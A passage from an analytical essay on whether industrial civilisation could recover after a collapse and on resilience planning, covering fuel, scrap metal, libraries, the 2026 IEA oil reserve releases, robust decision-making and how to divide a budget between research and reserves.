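Rodriguez's best guess was that industry would take 10,000 years to appear if history were run again, or 90,000 years if Britain had been very lucky. She guessed that what survived the collapse would make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. She thought leftover goods would do little more than offset depleted resources, so nearly all of this speed-up would have to come from knowledge and people.

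She also put the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%, by comparing the waiting time with the chance that a natural disaster would kill everyone first. The calculation assumes that people would industrialise again if they had long enough, which pessimists doubt. When she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she now thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time. MacAskill is more hopeful in his notes to *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that even 15 °C of warming would not take North America, Europe or China past the temperatures that kill the main crops, though crops that survive can still yield very little.

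### Industry without easy fuel

The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook on rebuilding civilisation, thinks a shortage of heat would be the biggest obstacle to doing so. In an Aeon essay reposted by Subrealism (2016), he estimates that a hectare of coppice, woodland that people cut and let regrow, supplies as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. Replacing the roughly 50 million tonnes that Britain mined in 1850 would have taken up to 10 million hectares of coppice, almost half the island. By 1900 Britain was mining about 225 million tonnes, and replacing that would have taken one to two times the island's area.

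Wood might be enough to start an industry where forests are large and the population is small, and some Brazilian steelworks run on charcoal today. But Dartnell, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, points out that coal, iron and steam engines each helped to produce more of the others. Early engines wasted nearly all their fuel, which mattered little at a coal mine. People who had to grow their fuel might not run such inefficient engines long enough to learn how to build better ones. Survivors with an engineering textbook could skip some of the early designs, but they would still need accurate tools to build an efficient engine.

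Coal has not run out, even near the surface. *What We Owe the Future* puts the energy in surface coal reserves at 7,800 exajoules in 2010, slightly more than people got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. People used only about 44 exajoules of fossil fuel energy between 1800 and 1850, and a single mine in Wyoming holds more than half that much. If about 40% of the coal people burn comes from surface mines, the surface reserves will last roughly another century at present rates. MacAskill therefore sees a reason besides the climate to leave some of this coal in the ground.

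Oil would be harder to replace, since most of the shallow deposits are gone and survivors could not drill offshore. Rodriguez suggests alcohol from plants as a fuel for vehicles, but keeping even one car running would take a very large area of land. Wind and water could provide electricity on a small scale. A traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, only a little more than the 40,000 that one European uses in all forms of energy. Argentina and Brazil industrialised with little coal, but they could buy machines from countries that had plenty.

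### Scrap metal and libraries

Readers of *Why safety is not safe* disagreed about whether survivors of a collapse could get metal. Some said that people had already mined the ores within reach of simple tools and had scattered the metal too widely to gather up again. Others replied that ruined cities would be richer in metal than any natural ore, which is the more convincing view for the main metals. Copper ore is usually less than 1% copper, while old copper wire is almost pure. Roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel are in use, and if only 1% of it escaped rust, that would equal about 60 years of world iron production at the 1850 rate. But melting steel takes a lot of heat, so survivors with plenty of scrap would still be short of fuel.

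Other materials would be harder to obtain. According to Rodriguez, people have used up most of the easily reached sulphur, which is needed to make the acid used in fertiliser production, but survivors could get it from pyrite, a common mineral. They could also get small amounts of phosphorus from crushed bones. She cites some encouraging examples of improvisation. In the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and civilians in the Bosnian War made floating generators out of car alternators. However, survivors' great-grandchildren would not have grown up around machines as these people did.

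Books could preserve much of what survivors would need to know. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts longest. A collapse caused by shortages might destroy fewer libraries than a nuclear war would, unless people burned the books for warmth.

People have sometimes lost useful skills. Europeans had largely forgotten how to make concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing. The Torres Islanders in the Pacific forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. MacAskill's notes to *What We Owe the Future* describe how the Tasmanians, cut off from Australia by rising seas, gradually stopped making bone tools and eating fish. Neither the Torres Islanders nor the Tasmanians had books, but books are poor at teaching skills that depend on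 practice, such as surgery.

Survivors would also need enough food to support people who could study. Farmers close to starvation can't risk a harvest on an experiment, so they may stay poor for centuries. Rodriguez thinks that if they mastered the methods of eighteenth-century Britain, each farm worker could feed five other people, which would leave many people free for workshops and schools.

MacAskill uses Hiroshima as an example of how quickly people can rebuild. Astral Codex Ten quotes his account, in which a limited train service ran the day after the bomb and 30% of homes had electricity within two weeks. But Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it, and rwallace's third premise implies that there would be no such help after a global collapse.

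### A second collapse

A society that recovered could collapse again, and the first collapse would be evidence that industrial societies are fragile. MacAskill's notes to *What We Owe the Future* give an example. Someone gives a 90% probability to the view that the chance of collapse in a century is 1%, and a 10% probability to the view that it is 40%. That person puts the overall chance of collapse at about 5%. After a collapse, the 40% view becomes much more likely, and the chance of another collapse rises to about 33%. MacAskill thinks a more realistic calculation would give a smaller rise.

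By then the fuel that is easy to extract might be gone. Rodriguez thinks there would be enough resources to recover once or perhaps a few times, but is much less sure there would be enough for many recoveries.

The two disasters in the revised table may therefore not be equally bad. If the optimist policy fails, people will have burned much of the accessible coal before the collapse. A society that conserved its coal, then stagnated and collapsed, would leave more for the survivors. If recovery took 3,700 years in the first case and 1,000 in the second, maximin would again favour the sceptic policy. With a 90% chance that the optimists are right, the stagnation risk would have to be about 35% to reverse the ranking of the two policies, compared with 9% if recovery took 3,700 years in both cases.

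## Resilience planning when nobody knows whether technology will suffice

If both confidence in technology and caution about it can end in disaster, a government may look for measures that help whether or not technology suffices. The usual proposal is to invest in resilience, so that society can absorb a shock and recover. A resilient society is more likely to survive if a technology arrives ten years late, even if nobody predicted the delay. But money spent on reserves and backup equipment can't be spent on research, so the government still has to decide how much to spend on each.

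### Efficiency, prevention and living with less

Making a system more efficient often makes it less resilient. A car maker that receives parts on the day it needs them saves on warehouses, but has to stop production when a delivery fails. After an earthquake in 2011 cut off many of its suppliers, Toyota began asking suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of computer chips. When chips ran short worldwide in early 2021, Toyota kept building cars while its rivals shut assembly lines. By September the shortage had outlasted the stocks, and Toyota cut its planned production for the month by 40%.

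Prevention, such as naval escorts in the Strait of Hormuz, makes a shock less likely, while resilience, such as a tank of diesel behind a hospital, makes it less harmful. If a shortage that would cost $100 million has a 10% chance of happening each year, the average loss is $10 million a year, and halving either the chance or the harm saves $5 million a year. But resilience has a large advantage when nobody knows which shock is coming, because the escorts protect only against attacks on ships, while the tank helps whether a war, a storm or a strike has stopped the deliveries.

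A household that halves its fuel use will still go cold when deliveries stop if it has stored none, but any fuel it has stored will last twice as long. In *Voluntary simplification as an alternative to collapse*, Alexander (2014) re-examines why Tainter dismissed the idea that a society could choose to live more simply. Tainter's main reason was that solving problems usually takes more energy. In a version posted on the website Resilience, Alexander replies that complexity eventually becomes a problem in itself. He argues that even if industrial civilisation can't become sustainable, simplification is the most effective way to make it resilient. This is plausible for a household that can grow vegetables and heat one room, but less so for a hospital or a water company, which needs backup equipment and people trained to run it.

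### What the oil reserves achieved in 2026

The largest recent test of a stockpile began in March 2026, when IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil after war nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz. They had released about 330 million by 15 October and expected to exceed the original total, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Over those seven months, the releases averaged about 1.5 million barrels a day, roughly a seventh of the supply the world lost at the start of the crisis.

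The reserves eased the shortage but did not end it. Abnett and Hansen (2026), in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, report that diesel prices reached record highs in many markets, partly because wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. Crude oil reserves do little to relieve a diesel shortage if refineries can't process the crude. Occhino (2026), in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*, puts the remaining public stocks at about 1.1 billion barrels, of which just over 200 million are diesel. The US reserve had fallen to about 284 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982, and was heading for about 243 million. The energy secretary warned that draining it too far could damage the salt caverns that hold the oil.

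A rough calculation suggests oil reserves are fairly cheap. Suppose a government buys a barrel for $75 and could have earned 4% a year on the money. After 15 years the barrel has cost it about $135, plus perhaps $7 for storage. A government that sold at the April 2026 peak of $144 would have roughly broken even, and one that sold later would have lost money. But releasing reserves also lowers the price of oil the government doesn't own. If a group of countries imports 20 million barrels a day, and the release makes each barrel $5 cheaper, the group saves $100 million a day.

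### Spare capacity and separate failures

Spare capacity does the same job as a stockpile for things that are hard to store. Electricity grid operators keep enough power stations on standby to cover the sudden loss of the largest one. Oil producers also have spare capacity, but most of it is in Gulf countries, so in 2026 much of it was behind the same blocked strait as the normal supply.

A second supplier likewise helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose each of two suppliers fails in 5% of years. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same year about once in 400 years. But if war stops both in 3% of years, a buyer will lose both about once in 33 years. The farmers around Chaco had this problem when they added partners whose fields depended on much the same rain.

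In 2010, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Japanese public and private investors then put $250 million into an Australian mining company to secure a more independent supplier. The investment reduced Japan's dependence on China, whose share of Japan's supply fell from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade, but Japan had to support a mine that might have failed without help.

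Engineers can also divide a system into parts that fail separately. On 28 April 2025, the electricity grid collapsed across mainland Spain and Portugal. The lines to France disconnected automatically within seconds, so the failure did not spread across Europe. Later that day, power from France and Morocco helped restart the Spanish grid. Complete isolation would have slowed the recovery, so it was useful to have connections that could disconnect in an emergency and reconnect afterwards.

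Some measures of this kind cost very little. Occhino reports that in October 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to stagger maintenance at their refineries so that plants wouldn't go offline at the same time.

### Food without the usual inputs

Modern farming depends on fuel, fertiliser and long-distance transport, so an energy shortage can become a food shortage. Corentin Biteau, who forecast a long decline in energy supplies, discusses remedies in the third post of his series *The great energy descent*. He points to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after shocks such as a 10% fall in world farm output or a loss of industry. Its proposals include seaweed, protein extracted from leaves, and food that farmers would normally give to animals.

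Denmark has already tried feeding people with animal feed on a national scale. In 1917 the war at sea cut off its imports of grain and fodder. The government had farmers slaughter most of their pigs, people ate much of the grain the pigs would have eaten, and the country avoided famine.

The same method could make up for a large loss of food today. Farmers harvest about 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year, and animals eat roughly a third of it. That billion tonnes contains enough calories for about 4.5 billion people, though part of it already reaches people as meat, milk and eggs. A 10% fall in the cereal harvest would remove about 300 million tonnes, which the world could replace by diverting less than a third of the feed to people. It would be harder to get the grain to people who can't afford it, and to persuade meat eaters and livestock farmers to give it up.

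Seaweed and leaf protein are much less certain. Biteau says only that these foods could theoretically feed everyone, and no country has tried to live on them. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of producing them at that scale until the farms and factories are built. A government could learn a lot by paying for a few working factories in normal times.

Another proposal is for farmers to make nitrogen fertiliser on site with solar electricity. A hectare of maize needs perhaps 170 kilograms of nitrogen. Making that much would take about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, even if small equipment used twice as much energy as a large electric factory. A hectare of solar panels could therefore supply well over a hundred hectares of maize. The equipment would probably cost more per tonne than a large gas-fed plant, but it would keep working if a war stopped exports from the Gulf.

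### Planning without agreed probabilities

Knowing what these measures can do doesn't tell a government which to buy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a method for decisions under deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, the right model of the world, or how to value the results. As Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe it, robust decision-making works as follows:

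1. The planners list the actions they could take, the facts they can't control, the possible relationships between them, and the standards by which different people would judge the outcome.
2. A computer combines these into hundreds or even millions of possible futures.
3. It runs each strategy in each future and calculates its regret compared with the best strategy for that future.
4. The planners pick a strategy with low regret in most futures, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails badly.
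5. They use the failures to design a better strategy, often one that changes when certain signals appear, and test it again.
6. If some failures remain, they work out how likely those futures would have to be for a different strategy to be the better choice.

Most planning begins with probabilities and then looks for the best strategy. Robust decision-making leaves probabilities until the end, when people may need to agree on only one or two. A signal to change strategy has to come early enough to act on. Suppose the town with the shrinking aquifer agrees to cut pumping once the water table drops below a certain depth. If the necessary pipes and meters take three years to install, a signal that comes with only two years of water left is too late.

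### Testing strategies for growth and pollution

Lempert and colleagues used the method to study how the world could combine economic growth with a healthy environment through the twenty-first century. Their model divides the world into a rich North and a poor South, and tracks income, population and pollution. Pollution above a certain threshold damages the environment, but nobody knows the threshold until pollution crosses it. A later generation then sees the damage and chooses its own policy.

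Innovation appears in the model as the decoupling rate, the speed at which pollution per unit of output falls. If decoupling is faster than economic growth, pollution shrinks without any new policy. Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether this will happen, so the researchers' main comparisons covered decoupling rates from −1% to 5% a year and economic growth from 0% to 4%. Governments could speed up decoupling with measures such as a pollution tax, at an uncertain cost.

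They scored each future in four ways, to reflect people's different values. Two scores counted income and length of life, one for the North and one for the world, and the other two also counted the state of the environment. Each score is an average yearly rate of improvement. On the world score for income and length of life, the twentieth century rates 2.1%, and the 1930s and 1940s less than 1%. A regret of one percentage point is therefore like replacing the twentieth century with a hundred years of depression and world war.

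| Strategy | What governments do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the Course | Nothing extra | Economic growth outpaces decoupling |
| Slight Speed-Up | Add 1 point to decoupling in both regions | Growth is well ahead of decoupling |
| Crash Effort | Add 2 points in the North and 4 in the South | Pollution would have fallen anyway |
| No Increase | Make decoupling keep up with growth, whatever it costs | Cutting pollution is very expensive |
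| Safety Valve | Aim for the same, but ease off if the cost exceeds 1% of output | Pollution turns out to be deadly |

The first three belong to a set of 16 fixed strategies, all of which failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures. Slight Speed-Up looked excellent when judged only on income and longevity in the North, but it had regrets of more than two points in many futures when judged on the whole world and its environment.

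No Increase did better because it demands more effort only when pollution would otherwise grow. In the future where it did worst, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as past experience suggests, and the policy wrecked an economy that could have grown by 7.5% a year. The policy scored −7% in that future, while another strategy would have scored 6%.

Safety Valve was designed to avoid this. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend a similar device for climate policy, to make sure emission cuts happen but don't become too expensive. A government could do this by selling as many pollution permits as companies want at a fixed maximum price. In its worst future, Safety Valve lets pollution grow until epidemics kill much of the South's population. It scores −10% there, but even the best alternative scores −2%.

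To judge how much this matters, the researchers generated 5,000 futures and kept the 2,278 with plausible population figures. Safety Valve had a regret above two points in 51 of them. Strict targets would become the better choice only if each of those 51 were nearly ten times as likely as any other future, which would give them a combined probability of almost 19%. When the researchers allowed for a sudden technological advance that doubled the decoupling rate, the threshold fell to five times as likely, or about 12% in total. People who disagree about many details may still agree on whether the probability of such futures is above or below 12%.

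These thresholds depend on the researchers' choices, however. They decided how widely each uncertain quantity could vary and treated the 51 bad futures as equally likely. A wider range for the harm done by pollution could have produced more failures. Their model also leaves out education and scientific research, so it can't be used to compare spending on research with other policies. They say the exercise isn't detailed enough to guide real decisions.

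One of their results shows why they don't just choose the strategy with the smallest maximum regret. In a random sample of 5,000 futures, No Increase was the best of five strategies by that rule, yet it had higher regret than doing nothing in many of the futures. The sample had also missed the future in which No Increase had a regret of 13 points, and the rule can lead to a different choice whenever somebody finds a worse case.

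### Research or emission cuts

*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) models a planner who each year divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary investment and research, and decides how much carbon to emit. Research raises the yearly chance of discovering a technology that ends emissions. The planner learns which of 20 possible levels of severity the damage from warming will follow only after temperatures have risen by somewhere between 1.5 °C and 2.5 °C.

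The planner is uncertain about how productive ordinary investment will be, how much a given amount of carbon warms the planet (the study uses 144 estimates from climate models), how harmful the warming will be, and whether research will succeed. To represent aversion to uncertainty, Barnett and colleagues have the planner prepare for probabilities that are worse than the best estimates. The model includes a penalty for moving far from those estimates, so the planner doesn't simply assume the worst, as someone following maximin would. Lowering the penalty makes the planner more cautious.

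| Aversion to uncertainty | Research, share of output | The same, if averse only to uncertainty about research | The same, if averse only to uncertainty about damage | Emissions, billion tonnes of carbon a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 0.63% | 0.63% | 9.32 |
| Moderate | 1.44% | 1.23% | 0.67% | 9.01 |
| Stronger | 3.34% | 2.23% | 0.71% | 8.48 |

The most cautious planner in the table spends more than five times as much on research as the one who trusts the estimates, but emits only 9% less. The cautious planner's 3.34% share is more than the world now spends on all research. Most of the extra research spending comes from uncertainty about whether research will succeed, which is surprising because people usually invest less in projects they doubt.

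Barnett and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. A cautious planner expects the discovery to take longer, which makes research less attractive. In a simplified version of the model, the median wait rises from about 33 years to 43 with moderate aversion and 66 with stronger aversion. But a discovery would also end the planner's worry about future emissions, and a more cautious planner values that relief more. The second effect is larger over most of the range they tested, but not at the extreme. In the simplified version, research rises from 0.75% of output to about 2.9% as the planner becomes more cautious, then falls to 1.55% when the planner is so pessimistic that a discovery seems very far away.

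The planner also responds to news, as Lempert and colleagues recommend. Just before the severity of the damage becomes known, the planner with stronger aversion typically spends 5.9% of output on research. Afterwards, spending can fall below 0.4% if the news is good or exceed 9.5% if it is bad. Typical emissions drop by 10% to 12% once the severity is known. Waiting would save some money, but the planner spends a good deal beforehand because the damage might turn out to be severe.

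The study gives a good reason not to treat doubt about technology as an argument against research. It is weaker evidence for putting research ahead of emission cuts, because the discovery in the model ends all emissions at once. Real replacements for fossil fuels come one at a time and take decades to build. A technology that removed half of all emissions over 30 years would relieve much less of the planner's worry. Barnett and colleagues describe their figures as illustrations of how these mechanisms work. Their planner also cannot build up reserves.

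### Dividing a budget between research and reserves

A small example shows how reserves and research affect each other. Suppose a country has a budget of ten units to prepare for the loss of a vital mineral. Each unit spent on research adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of finding a substitute, and each unit spent on reserves adds two years' supply. If p is the yearly chance of a solution and T is the number of years the supply lasts, then

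chance of a solution in time = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>

In the first two cases below, only research can provide a solution. In the last case, a war has interrupted the supply, and there is also a 20% chance each year that the supply will resume.

| Research | Reserves | Four years' supply left | Thirty years' supply left | Four years' supply left, but imports may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 34% | 96% | 76.0% |
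| 8 | 2 | 49% | 94% | 92.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 52% | 90% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 48% | 82% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 8 | 33% | 61% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |

With four years left and no other way out, a mixture is clearly best, because reserves give researchers more time and research makes each extra year more valuable. With thirty years left, researchers already have enough time, so the whole budget should go to research. The same is true whenever the existing supply will last at least about as long as the whole budget could extend it, which is 20 years here. If the supply is likely to resume anyway, reserves alone are best. The right division therefore depends on whether the country faces an interruption or a permanent loss, and on how soon.

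The best division between research and reserves depends much less on how productive research is. Suppose each unit of research adds only a fifth as much to the yearly chance of success. With four years left, the best division is still six units of research and four of reserves, although the overall chance of success drops from 52% to about 13%. An optimist and a sceptic whose estimates of research productivity differed by a factor of five could therefore still support the same budget.

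They would disagree about whether to rely on the result. A 13% chance is far too low for a society that would collapse without the mineral, and the sceptic would want to spend some of the money on learning to live without it. The example also assumes that each further unit achieves as much as the last. If the first units of research bring the largest gains, as the evidence on patents suggests, a mixture becomes attractive in more cases.

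### What resilience costs

One objection is that resilience makes a society poorer. If a government puts 1% of national income into reserves every year, people have about 1% less to spend on other things. If this also reduces investment and growth falls from 2% to 1.9% a year, income will be about 5% lower after 50 years. Whether that is too much depends on the losses the reserves prevent. Spending 1% of income a year to avoid losing 20 years' income is worthwhile, on average, if it removes a yearly risk of more than one in 2,000. If the loss would be only a tenth of one year's income, the yearly risk removed would have to be more than one in ten. The case for expensive preparations is therefore strong for food and energy, and weak for most other goods.

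Tainter's work suggests a deeper objection, that safeguards add complexity. Someone has to inspect the tanks, rotate the food and train the backup crew. If resilience requires a reserve of problem-solving capacity, as Tainter argues, a government that creates a new agency for every danger could use up the reserve it is trying to protect.

A general reserve includes money, energy and skilled people that a society can turn to any problem. *Energy and Existential Sustainability* (Tainter, 2013) links such reserves to existential problems, which threaten a society's existence or way of life. Marcus Aurelius could spend his treasury on plague or war, whereas a barrel of oil helps only with a shortage of fuel. But money can't buy fuel that nobody has for sale. A sensible government would keep stocks of the few things it can't replace quickly, and otherwise rely on general reserves.

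A resilience plan can also use simple safeguards. Biteau notes that high-tech efficiency measures can make cars and buildings harder to maintain and repair. A hand pump beside an electric one adds little complexity, and many people can repair it.

### When reserves only delay the problem

Reserves delay a shortage, but they don't stop a resource from running out. The 1.1 billion barrels of oil that IEA governments still hold would meet world demand for about eleven days. A society that uses its reserves to carry on as before will face the same shortage later, without any reserves left.

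People can wait out an interruption, but in a permanent decline they need to use the extra time to build replacements or learn to use less. A government could require this by attaching a plan to each release of reserves. For example, it could allow the town to draw on its emergency water only if it also cut its pumping each month. If no substitute arrives, the only lasting protection is the ability to live on renewable flows, and reserves can make that change less abrupt.

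People may also make less effort when they know a safety net exists. Companies may store less fuel if they expect the government to release its own, just as people build houses behind a new seawall. Lempert and colleagues' model has a version of this problem. In some futures, the later generation protects itself from environmental damage and keeps its economy growing, but lets the environment decline.

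The usual remedy is to make the safety net unattractive for everyday use. A government can sell emergency fuel at a high price, or require companies to hold their own stocks. IEA members have agreed on only six joint releases since 1974, according to Occhino, so they don't appear to treat their reserves as a routine supply. Even if a safety net weakens efforts to prevent shortages, it may still be worth having. For example, if a reserve cuts the harm from a shortage by 60%, but the carelessness it encourages raises the chance of one from 10% to 15%, the average loss still falls by 40%.

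### Keeping up support for decades

Preparation may also fail because people lose patience. Biteau argues that politicians and companies rarely plan more than a few years ahead, and that voters punish anyone who asks for sacrifices. He mentions Jimmy Carter, who told Americans in 1977 that energy was their greatest challenge apart from preventing war, and lost the next election. He also notes that a fuel tax increase set off the "yellow vest" protests in France, and that governments in Bolivia and Nigeria backed down after trying to end fuel subsidies.

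These cases are mixed evidence. Carter also faced high inflation and a hostage crisis in Iran. The protests were about measures that raised people's daily costs, and a modest stockpile does not do that. But stockpiles have their own political weakness, because a government can sell them when it wants money or lower prices. Occhino reports that the United States has released more than 500 million barrels from its reserve since 1985, and a government audit attributed only a little over half of that to emergencies such as wars. The Trump administration promised to fill the reserve "right to the top", but the 2026 crisis drained it further.

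Resilience measures keep support more easily if they are also useful in ordinary years. Insulation lowers heating bills whether or not there is a fuel shortage, and a second supplier can bring down prices. A legal duty helps sustain measures that are useful only in a crisis. Since the 1970s, IEA members have had to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports, and the rule has stayed in force through decades of cheap oil. The rule doesn't bind the United States, which now exports more oil than it imports, and the American reserve has no target size.
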